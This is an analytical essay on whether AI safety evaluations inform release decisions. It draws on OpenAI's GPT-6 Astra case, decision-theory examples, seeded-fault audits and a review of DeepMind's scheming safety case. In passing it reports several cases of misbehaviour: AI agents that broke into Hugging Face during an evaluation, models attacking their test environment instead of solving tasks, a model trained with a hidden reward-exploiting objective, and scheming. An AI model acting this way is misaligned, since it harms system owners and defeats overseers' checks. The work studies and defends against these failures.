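OpenAI has left a much fuller record of what happened with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

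According to the announcement, internal evaluations over a few days showed a large improvement in coding and hacking. The company reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August, based on these results and expert assessments. The next day it said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's staff kept testing Astra. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The evaluators suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in its training data, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Evaluators who were testing only as a formality would have been unlikely to doubt their own test after a perfect score. During the new test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. Experts also had it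 break out of a hardened browser and, separately, take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model was Critical.

However, OpenAI had another reason to slow down. Earlier that summer, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. Axios reported that, in the same week as the Astra announcement, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company names both the break-in and the Astra results as causes of the slowdown. Its three posts make it possible to separate them, at least roughly:

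| What OpenAI did | What prompted it, by its own account |
|---|---|
| Paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks | The break-in |
| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | The break-in, with the Astra results adding urgency |
| Paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The Astra results |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, in addition to training and tests | The Astra results |
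| Limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first | The finding that Astra was Critical |

OpenAI wrote this account itself and could benefit from it. A delay looks more responsible if a company's own test caused it than if a break-in did, and a model that is almost too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that when the launch began on 3 September, OpenAI also said the model surpassed Anthropic's best and came meaningfully close to artificial general intelligence. But OpenAI attributed the training pause to the break-in, which a company that only wanted credit for its tests is unlikely to have done. The measures also took substantial resources, as OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored.

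The test result led to action partly because OpenAI had decided in advance that a Critical model would need safeguards even during development, so staff did not first have to argue about whether the result mattered. They also acted when they could no longer rule out the danger, more than three weeks before they were confident of it.

The reason the delay ended is less clear. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test inspired by the break-in, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement if Astra did not recognise the test.

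From this and other work, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, so about one in twelve got past it, though OpenAI had classifiers and monitoring behind it. The company did not say what rate would have been too low to release Astra, so the decision to slow down is much easier to trace to a test result than the decision to go ahead.

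## How to tell whether a check still informs decisions

OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would count as failing for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether any realistic result would have stopped its release. Decision theorists measure how much a test helps a decision by its value of information, which is the expected outcome when someone decides after seeing the result, minus the best expected outcome they could get by deciding without it.

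### What a test result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and releasing a safe one does none. Holding a model back does 5 units of harm whether or not it is dangerous, because customers go without it. With no test, releasing the model has an expected harm of 10% × 100 = 10 units, so the developer should hold it back, which does only 5.

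Now give the developer a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The test will flag this model with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, and the developer will then hold it. The model will be dangerous and escape the test with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the developer will then release it. The expected cost is

0.17 × 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.85,

so the test is worth 5 − 2.85 = 2.15. A perfect test would be worth 4.5.

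A bad test might flag 10% of models whether they are dangerous or safe. The chance of danger is still 10% after either result, so a developer who understands the test will hold the model regardless, and the test is worth nothing. A developer who trusts it as much as the good test will release the model 90% of the time. The expected cost is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, compared with 5 for holding the model without a test.

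Finally, the developer may have already decided to release the model whatever the test shows. The expected loss is then 10, and even a perfect test cannot reduce it.

| Situation | Expected cost | Gain from the test |
|---|---|---|
| No test, so the developer holds the model | 5 | – |
| Good test, and the developer acts on the result | 2.85 | 2.15 |
| Uninformative test, and the developer knows it | 5 | 0 |
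| Uninformative test that the developer trusts | 9.5 | −4.5 |
| Perfect test, but release is already fixed | 10 | 0 |

Staff could run the test flawlessly in every one of these cases, and the system cards might look much the same.

In the example, releasing the model is the better choice only if the chance of danger is below 5%. The good test raises that chance from 10% to 47% if it flags the model and lowers it to 2.4% if it does not, so releasing is better only when the test does not flag the model. No developer knows the real costs and probabilities, but a developer can still ask whether any plausible result of an evaluation would change its release decision, and the evaluation informs that decision only if one would.

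*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves a general version of the last row for companies that repeatedly evaluate a deployed AI agent. If the company cannot repair the agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the evaluations have no benefit to justify their cost, however large or frequent they are. Less obviously, they are also worthless if repairs are free and unlimited, because the company would fix everything anyway.

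Safety audits have failed in this way with fatal results. Five years before the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, an audit raised the problem of leaving the fire pumps on manual control, but nobody used that finding to change how the platform ran. HSMsearch's *Why safety audits fail* recounts that the pumps were on manual during the disaster, which killed 167 people, and that staff could not reach the controls to start them.

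A weak test can do harm even if people interpret it correctly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI advice, shows that advice can lead people to skip valuable checks before it is precise enough to replace them. In the paper's mathematics, this cannot happen when there are only two possibilities, as in the example above. But a real AI model can be dangerous in several ways, and a reassuring cybersecurity result might lead a busy team to check less carefully for biological risks.

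### Probative blindness

Evidence is probative if it helps to prove something. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. The developer that trusts the uninformative test is a simple case, because it becomes more confident without learning anything.

Rae and Alexander find the phenomenon in everyday safety work and, with hindsight, in accidents. They describe its characteristics and causes so that people can examine their current activities before an accident reveals the problem.

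The Nimrod safety case is an example of a check that did not inform decisions. The people preparing it did not treat an open hazard as evidence that the aircraft might be unsafe. The ministry was already confident that the aircraft was safe, and the signed document gave it formal grounds for that confidence.

When a check no longer informs decisions, one likely cause is that people disregard unwelcome evidence, and another is that they never look for it. In *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a message to a mailing list, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2014) summarised a lecture on probative blindness as being about "people ignoring or not seeking contrary evidence", and thought the idea could well apply to the testing of the Boeing 787. An AI developer might study every result carefully and still fail to seek contrary evidence, if it had chosen tests that its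 model was bound to pass.

People may also test for the wrong thing. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that safety management depends on the theories behind it, and that major accidents have proved some of those theories wrong. For example, a developer that thinks danger comes mainly from a model's expert knowledge will test for knowledge and may miss a model that is dangerous because it is persistent.

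Critics of safety cases think the format encourages the problem, since trying to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. Provan and Rae discuss this argument in their podcast episode *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, and Rae finds it a little paradoxical. People look for hazards in order to make a system safer, so every safety activity involves an implicit claim of safety, and defenders of safety cases say that a written claim at least gives the regulator something to check. Rae would rather find out what works than argue about what should work. But most of the research comes either from people heavily invested in safety cases or from critics who point to an accident, and neither group is likely to persuade the other.

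There is a little evidence on audits. According to Bateman, writing on the forum of Safeguard magazine, Ben Hutchinson's research found that health and safety audits were poor at detecting weak signals of impending disaster and served more as a source of comfort.

Probative blindness often accompanies ritual compliance, but either can occur alone. The hospital managers filed a "sea of green" that they did not believe, a ritual that reassured hardly anyone. A team that thinks hard about a badly designed test and believes the result gets false assurance without any ritual. To tell which is present, an investigator needs evidence of what people did with a check's results as well as what they believed about them.

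### A log of changed decisions

The most direct evidence is a log of the decisions that a check has changed. Before each evaluation, someone has to write down what the company plans to do with the model, because people who already know the result will find it hard to remember what they had intended. Once the result is in, the same person writes down the new plan, who changed it and why.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that developers specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they develop it. They would also decide whether experts will analyze the result or whether it will lead automatically to a verdict. If nobody can name a decision at that stage, the evaluation probably won't inform one later.

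The log should include investigations as well as launches. *Does AI Help or Harm?* suggests that audits of AI advice should record follow-up testing, verification and searches alongside final choices. If a strange score leads staff to read another hundred transcripts, it has informed their work, even if they then release the model on schedule.

Many organisations have the form for such a log but do not fill it in. HSMsearch describes handsomely bound audit reports in which the columns for responsibilities, deadlines and sign-out are empty. Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* summarises a survey in which most practitioners thought that audits offered more than a site's own assessment, partly because they uncovered major risks the site had not known about. They were more divided over whether auditing had too few success stories, such as actions that reduced a risk. A log would give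 them better evidence than impressions, as would a company's own version of the Belfer Center's search for public responses.

Zhang and Esposito reconstructed part of such a log for an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for micro1, a recruitment company. Reviewers scored 2,611 interviews between March and August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. The company changed how the live agent behaved only three times, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Reviewers therefore kept scoring interviews for three months while the log recorded no change to the live agent that could have been a response to their scores.

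The company did not necessarily ignore the findings. Its engineers kept working, and the 29 July update contained two months of development. The company also evaluated 910 recordings from versions it had not yet released, and those evaluations may have influenced what it put into service. Zhang and Esposito interpret a queue of findings as a sign that a company lacks the capacity to make repairs and has more information than it can use.

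After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's reliability rose by about half a standard deviation, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical issues. They do not credit the company's evaluations for these improvements, as the company could easily have done, because there was no similar agent without evaluations to compare it with, and reliability also shifted between the logged updates.

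The raw scores would also have misled the company, because they stopped improving when a stricter reviewer joined, although the agent was still getting better. If a manager had ordered a repair because of those scores, the log would have shown a documented result and a prompt decision, but the decision would have been a response to the new reviewer's strictness rather than to a fault in the agent.

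A log can also make a useful check look useless. In the example, the developer holds the model by default, and the main benefit of the good test is that it allows release 83% of the time. A log that counted only delays would miss this benefit. A log may also be empty by chance. If only 1% of models were dangerous, the developer would release by default, and the same test would flag about 11% of all models. A developer with four major releases a year would then have a 64% chance of seeing no flags in one year and a 10% chance of seeing none in five years.

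### Whether the decision came first

Evaluations should happen "in good time to influence decisions rather than after the fact", according to *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). An auditor can check this by making a timeline of when the test finished, when somebody understood the result, when staff drafted the conclusion and when the approver signed. The timeline should also include commercial commitments such as contracts and launch events. If the approver signs ten minutes after a 200-page report arrives, the report probably did not inform the approval.

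The auditor needs to be careful about how to date a result. Reviewers at micro1 typically signed off their scores about a week after an interview, so Zhang and Esposito recorded the interview date for the agent's state and the sign-off date for the finding. An AI developer also needs to know when the person with authority read the finding, which may be much later.

A test can come too early as well. Zhang and Esposito estimate how long an evaluation remains informative with the formula

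*s* = (*D*² − *P*₀) / *q*,

where *P*₀ is the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, *q* is the variance that unexplained changes add each week, and *D* is the size of change the company cares about. They set *D* to the largest change in reliability they had seen at an update, which gave about five weeks for the interviewing agent. The estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden shifts. Even so, findings from mid-April would have been a poor guide to the agent by mid-July.

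A developer may keep training a model or changing its safeguards before release. The dates of testing and release matter because the developer may have tested one snapshot and released another.

Dates can make a sound decision look suspicious. OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the tests began, but it had also agreed to release an earlier version if the results were alarming. A plan made before a test is harmless as long as the company can still change it without too much expense or disruption. Staff may also have seen preliminary results weeks before the formal report, so a decision that predates the report may still have followed the evidence. It is easier to make a predetermined decision look informed, because an approver who made up their mind in March can wait for the report in May and sign the next day.

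### Text reused between reports

An auditor can compare the conclusions in successive reports with a simple program. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and calculates

number of runs found in both texts / number of runs found in either.

The similarity score is 1 if the texts contain exactly the same runs of words and 0 if they share none. Descriptions of methods should be similar across reports, because developers repeat tests to compare models. The auditor should worry more about a safety conclusion that barely changes when the scores have changed a lot, or that does not cover a new test.

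Comparing the texts also shows what the later one leaves out. A reader who compared Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude 4 would have noticed at once that the Claude 4 report no longer included the warning about LAB-Bench.

Repetition is sometimes justified. As Rae explains in the podcast, a safety case may rest on the argument that the previous system was safe and nothing major has changed. This can be a good argument for a bridge, but it is weaker for a new AI model because the developer usually advertises how much has changed. It might still hold for a small update.

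Low overlap means very little now that a language model can reword last year's conclusion in seconds. Developers who knew that a regulator was measuring overlap would have a strong reason to do this, so the method will work best on older reports and on internal documents that nobody expected to be compared. No established level of overlap separates careful work from copying, but a high figure is a reason to ask the writer how the new results relate to the old sentence.

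### Predictions and changes of mind

Staff can also predict a test's results beforehand. Everyone who will interpret the results writes down, in private, how likely each possible result is and what they would recommend after each one. They should give exact probabilities, not the broad ranges that Anthropic's employees chose from in its survey.

Asking staff only to predict a check's result would be misleading. In the worked example, someone who always predicts that the test will not flag the model is right 83% of the time, yet the test is worth 2.15. A result can also surprise everyone without changing the decision. The most worrying outcome is that staff would recommend the same thing after every result they consider possible.

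The predictions also help to show who understands the test. Someone who knows what a virology test measures should be able to predict roughly how extra training in biology would affect the score, while someone who only runs the test may do no better than repeating last year's number. If even the experts predict badly, they may not understand the test well, or the results may contain information they could not have worked out in advance. An auditor would have to ask the experts to explain the result afterwards to find out which is true.

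People can easily name a result that would change their minds, then explain it away when it arrives. Employees may also give whatever answer sounds responsible, especially if a manager will read it. They could learn to recite a threshold, like the Jain worshippers who rehearse the correct meaning of each act. The answers are therefore more useful after several releases, when an auditor can look for cases where someone's stated condition was met and check what that person did.

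A stricter version tests how reviewers respond to a changed score instead of relying on what they say about themselves. In a rehearsal separate from any real launch, reviewers receive a draft report in which an important score has been altered, such as a virology result lowered from 0.58 to 0.20. If they write the same conclusion from the altered draft as from the original, the score is not affecting their conclusion.

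### Seeded faults

The altered score is an example of a seeded fault, a known problem that someone plants to see whether a check catches it. Airports have long used this method, which they call threat image projection, to test baggage screeners. X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of some passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback, and their employer learns how often they detect the planted items.

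*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these planted items. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work. The planted items also make targets less rare, so they may improve the search as well as measure it.

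The 88% probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find. The researchers asked 51 of them to judge 600 of the images, and they judged 34% unrealistic, after a correction for how the sample was drawn. Some items seemed to pass through other objects or float at odd angles. Others were where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to search for these mistakes instead of weapons.

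The problem was mostly in trays of loose objects, where 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend planting more items in bags but keeping some in trays, so that screeners don't stop looking there. They still consider the method useful, partly because screeners who detect more planted items also do better in a certification test. The scores seem to be better for judging how good screeners are at the job than for estimating how many weapons get through.

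In 2025, Anthropic planted a fault in a language model by training it to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The team that didn't find it could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data.

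The exercise tested whether an audit could find a serious problem that wasn't obvious from the model's ordinary behaviour. A run of clean audits on real models cannot show this. The exercise had four teams and one planted objective, so it gives only a rough idea of how much access matters. The training data also contained clues that Anthropic had added to create the objective, and a problem that arose by accident might leave fewer.

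Auditors that can only query a system sometimes find its flaws. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in programs that predict patient outcomes, using only queries and the predictions they returned. Eight of the flaws reversed the effect of a patient characteristic, for example by making older patients appear less likely to die, and the auditor found seven of these eight in all three attempts.

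One of the seven affected only 1% of patients, but it typically changed their odds of a bad outcome by a factor of about 47. The flaw the auditor missed every time affected 18% of patients but typically changed their odds by a factor of only 1.8, the smallest effect of the eight. This auditor seems to be better at finding large effects than common ones, a pattern that an overall detection rate would have hidden. The researchers had fixed their plan and judging rules before training any of the models, so they could not decide afterwards what counted as a success.

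People who plant faults can make them far too easy to find. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes a program that detects weaknesses in studies of climate policy. At first it caught every planted flaw, but the researchers then realised that the sentences they had planted contained the phrases the program searched for. In the next version, they removed supporting evidence from some papers and rewrote sections of others without those phrases.

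Secrecy can fail too. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a trial with 30 pieces of synthetic scientific work, 20 of which contained a total of 43 planted defects. The trial was supposed to be sealed, but an AI agent from a different company reviewed it and found that it was not. A misdirected file rule was part of the cause, but even without it, anyone could have worked out the answer key from the public program that planted the defects. The researchers accepted every finding and withdrew the claim that the trial was sealed.

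A fault can also be impossible to catch. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, counts a planted falsehood only if the agent could have found valid evidence against it before first relying on it, using its normal permissions and no information that only the evaluator has. Without access to such evidence, an agent could miss the falsehood however carefully it checked.

Even well-made planted faults may not expose a check's weakness if they are tested under the same conditions. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) looked for a defect that lets later parts of a text improperly influence how a language model processes earlier ones. One model's defect was invisible in any text of up to 257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers' original survey used texts of 48. They would have declared the model free of the defect if they had not questioned that length. Their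 planted faults were also tested at 48 tokens, so catching every one would not have revealed the problem.

People can plant only the faults they think of. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) makes this point and instead records every failure that actually happened during an audit of safety benchmarks. It describes five kinds, none visible in the reported numbers, and each could have materially changed the main findings if nobody had caught it. Such a record takes more work and reveals less about other audits, but it can include mistakes that nobody would have thought to plant.

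Developers should also interpret a perfect score cautiously. A reviewer who catches all ten planted faults might have a true detection rate as low as 74%, since a reviewer with that rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time.

### What if the check never fails?

Defenders of a safety evaluation that every model passes can argue that it may still be worth running, like a smoke alarm that has never gone off. They can add that every model may pass because the test exists.

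The arithmetic supports them on rare dangers. Suppose only one model in a thousand is dangerous, but releasing it would cost 4,000. Releasing a model without a test then has an expected cost of 4, slightly better than holding it, which costs 5. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags one safe model in a thousand reduces the expected cost to about 0.81. The test is therefore worth about 3.19, more than the good test in the first example. Yet it flags only about one model in 556, so a developer with four major releases a year would wait 139 years, on average, for a flag.

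The decision log for this test would very probably stay blank for an evaluator's whole career, but dropping the test for that reason would be a mistake. Seeded faults, which are problems planted deliberately to see whether the test catches them, are much more useful here. A check that catches 80% of problems has only a 0.03% chance of missing five independent seeded faults, so if it misses all five, its long record of passes is very weak evidence that there were no problems to find.

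The rarity of dangerous models does not justify every test, however. With the costs in the first example and a test that flags 10% of safe models, the developer would do better to release a flagged model anyway once fewer than about 0.65% of models are dangerous, because nearly all flags would be false alarms. Anyone defending the test has to show that a failure would be credible enough, or the harm bad enough, to change the decision.

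The number of times a check tries each task also matters. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) argues that audits structured to try each task only once miss the damage AI agents do. If an agent causes damage in 2% of its attempts at a task, a single trial has a 2% chance of revealing it, and a hundred independent trials have an 87% chance.

Deterrence is harder to assess because value-of-information calculations treat the chance that a model is dangerous as fixed. If engineers train a model more carefully because they know it will be tested, that chance might fall from 10% to 4%. The expected harm from a release that was going to happen anyway would then fall by 60%, even if nobody read the result, so the test would have worked somewhat like a protective step.

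This benefit depends on people expecting a failure to have consequences. Engineers who see a flagged model released on schedule will be less likely to expect them, and may know better than managers which tests can be ignored. Even when engineers take a test seriously, they might train the model to pass it without making the model safer. A developer that relies on deterrence should be able to name changes engineers made because they expected the test, and show that those changes helped with problems the test doesn't cover.

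Some evaluations inform decisions other than whether to release the next model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists several such uses, including improving the science of evaluation, giving early warning of jobs that AI may automate, and giving governments common evidence for debates about regulation. A test on a harmless model might teach evaluators how to get the best performance out of a dangerous one. These benefits count too, and an auditor can look for them in the same way, by asking who used the result and what they did differently.

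## How to design evaluations that keep informing decisions

A developer that finds an evaluation no longer affects any decision has to repair it or drop it. No one seems to have run trials at AI companies of how best to do this, so the evidence for the remedies below comes from single cases and other industries. Each remedy is also a procedure, so people can end up carrying it out by rote too.

### Deciding before the test

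Before running a test, a developer can write down which results will lead to which decision, so that nobody can set the standard after seeing the score. This repairs the links from result to claim and from claim to decision.

Setting risk thresholds in advance is an idea as old as safety frameworks. The UK government included it in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), written for the first international summit on AI safety. Most frameworks now have thresholds, but these describe broad dangers and seldom specify what score on a particular test would meet them.

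GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence that deciding in advance helps. OpenAI slowed down within a day under a rule it had already set, but outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the launch. This is only one case, and the decisions to slow down and to launch also differ in other ways.

Developers can fairly object that nobody knows how well a score predicts real harm. They could commit themselves to a strength of evidence instead. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and would release it only if the chance were below 5%. The odds that the model is safe are 9 to 1 and need to rise to 19 to 1. A result that justifies release must therefore be at least

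19 / 9 ≈ 2.1

times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. The developer can ask its experts beforehand which results, if any, would be that informative. If they can't name one, it has found this out before paying for the test.

The main drawback is that senior people have to spend time thinking about unpleasant results when they would rather be preparing a launch. The test may also find something the plan doesn't cover, so the developer can let the approver depart from the plan, provided that they publish the reason.

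A busy team could easily copy the evaluation plan from the last release, with cutoffs that no model will reach. Before testing starts, someone can check for this by applying the plan to the previous model's scores and to invented scores for an obviously dangerous model. The plan is useless if both sets of scores lead to the same decision.

### A reason and an expiry date for every item

A test can stop being a good measure of the danger it was chosen for when models change, and staff can lose track of why it was chosen when the people who chose it leave. Each test on the list should therefore come with a written reason for including it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it actually tested, and whether the two match. They use GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to show how people can overstate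 models' reasoning ability based on results from a good test.

"A model that scores below the experts is unlikely to help a novice with a virus" is a reason in this sense, but "We always run this before a launch" is not. Staff can also see from the first example that the test will stop being useful once models beat the experts. An incomplete written reason can mislead people, as half a theory about the wheel misled the students who inherited it, so it should mention what the test leaves out.

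A test normally continues until somebody objects to it, but one with an expiry date stops unless somebody argues for keeping it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for audit findings. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption failed. The paper warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A fixed expiry date is cruder, but it works even if nobody has noticed that an assumption no longer holds, so it makes sense to use both.

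There is little evidence on how well expiry dates work. The benchmark builder who told Li and colleagues about his did keep his prompts current, but that may be because he was more conscientious than the others.

Replacing tests is expensive and makes it harder to compare models over time. Running the old and new versions on the same model at least once makes comparison easier. People could also renew a test by pasting in last year's justification, so anyone who wants to keep one should have to name a decision or investigation it has influenced since the last renewal. For a test of a rare danger, which may never have influenced anything, they could instead show that it still catches deliberately planted faults.

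### Removing safety clutter

In 2018 Rae, Provan and two colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work itself safer. They wrote that clutter builds up when organisations do the same thing twice, apply a rule everywhere when it is useful only in some places, or specify more detail than the work needs. Clutter persists because adding a safety activity is much easier than removing one.

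AI developers could accumulate clutter in all these ways. A developer might run three sets of questions that measure the same knowledge of virology, or repeat every weapons test after a small update that could not have affected the results.

Having too many tests mainly weakens the link from result to claim, because it takes up the attention reviewers need to interpret results. Reviewers with 40 hours for 80 results can spend half an hour on each, and dropping half the tests would give them an hour for each of the rest. The Braithwaites' study of nursing homes supports this, since the inspectors with far fewer standards to check reached more consistent judgements. Anthropic has dropped some of its AI research tests, which shows that removal is possible.

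The fact that a test hasn't found anything so far is not enough reason to drop it, because it might later catch something rare and severe. Developers can also run less of a test without dropping it entirely. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, released a tool called optstop that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This should save computing time, but the tool can still produce precise scores that nobody needs.

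A launch team could get rid of an inconvenient test by calling it clutter, so the people who benefit from a faster launch should not decide alone which tests to drop. Requiring a set number of deletions each year would itself be a ritual. Where the law requires a developer to follow its published framework, the developer has to amend the framework before dropping a test it describes.

### Someone to argue that the system is unsafe

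People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. A developer can counteract this by asking someone to build the best argument that the system is unsafe, so that the safety claim again depends on the evaluation results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest public example for an AI model.

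The six reviewers had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and evaluation, and came from organisations including SaferAI and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, a technique they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

Google DeepMind had published the safety case in May 2025. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in internal use by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument had two premises:

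1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both a top human level of stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. The model lacked at least one of these abilities, as shown by its results on a set of tests.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The reviewers found weaknesses in each.

They challenged the first premise with two cases of severe harm that involved no stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

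The second example, Knight Capital, is weaker than the reviewers suggest. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which requires losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's losses were less than half the $1 billion threshold. Both cases were also accidents, whereas most of the safety case is about scheming. But the safety case's top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which also covers accidents, and CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the idea that severe harm takes exceptional skill.

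On the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

They then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case:

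- *The evaluations cannot support the claim.* The tests were narrow and partly overlapped, and nothing proved that the model had done its best. The reviewers also doubted that testing behaviour alone could ever justify such a high-stakes decision.
- *The case relies too much on human oversight.* It did not specify what the oversight consisted of, and it compared the model to a human employee, although a model can work faster and produce more than people can review.
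- *Testing the product is not enough.* Aviation and nuclear regulators also want assurance about how an organisation develops and manages its systems. This counter-case describes four independent ways in which a safety case based only on the product can fail.

The reviewers also listed nine gaps between the safety case and normal practice in safety engineering. The gap most relevant to ritual compliance is that they could not tell which decision the safety case was meant to support. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited it, but Google DeepMind's framework called this part of its approach exploratory. The reviewers came up with 14 possible purposes, from supporting a release to heading off regulation. They judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, which would be harsh if it was only research. They also called it unusually explicit and its evaluations thoughtful.

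It is unclear whether the review changed anything. Google DeepMind explained its top-level claim before the project started and could comment on a draft, but there was only one round of review. The safety case covered only the model's immediate successors over the following four months. The review appeared in April 2026, nearly a year after the safety case, so it could not have influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

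The review could easily be faster. It took about four months of one person's work, so six people working full time could have finished in about three weeks, which is how long SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer's cooperation might shorten this further. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading and write that, in closer contact with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

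This evidence is encouraging, but the reviewers were judging the value of their own work, and no second team reviewed the same safety case without trying to prove it unsafe. The structured method also missed four significant points, which the team found when it went back to its first impressions at the end. One was the assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot, with nothing in between.

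Two reviewers who weighed the evidence formally found that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, although its outputs were not directly useful. The exercise served its formative function for the reviewers, but the people who approve Google DeepMind's releases may have learned little from it. A developer that commissions such a review should require the approver to answer the counter-case personally.

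The role of official critic can become a ritual if everyone knows that objecting is part of the job. Critics may also reuse the objections that worked last time. Changing the critic for each release and recording which objections led to a change would both help. Having reviewers form their own opinions before discussing them is another easy precaution against agreeing too soon.

### Access for outside assessors, and a reply

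Barrett and colleagues worked mainly from public documents, so some of the gaps they found may have been gaps in what Google DeepMind published. An assessor with access to unpublished material can see how staff got from a score to a claim. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that outside evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and Charnock and colleagues propose to define levels of access.

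Evaluators need early access as much as they need deep access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees, and has begun to take on that role itself. Its business is evaluating models, so it has an obvious interest in the proposal, but the point about timing is sound, because an assessor who arrives a week before launch can influence very little.

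Giving outside auditors access creates security risks. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts and matched different kinds of access to the risks they create. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers using auditors who work for the company, instead of or alongside outsiders. Internal auditors pose less of a security risk but may be less independent. More frequent audits keep the findings current, but they interrupt the development and safety teams.

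Besides access, an assessor who finds a problem needs a reply from someone with the authority to fix it. OpenAI's correction of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's report is the best available evidence that giving assessors access works when they also get such a reply.

The developer also needs a chance to respond, because assessors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. That distinction is hard to enforce in practice, since Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its work on Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final text. Publishing the developer's comments beside the assessor's original wording would let readers judge for themselves.

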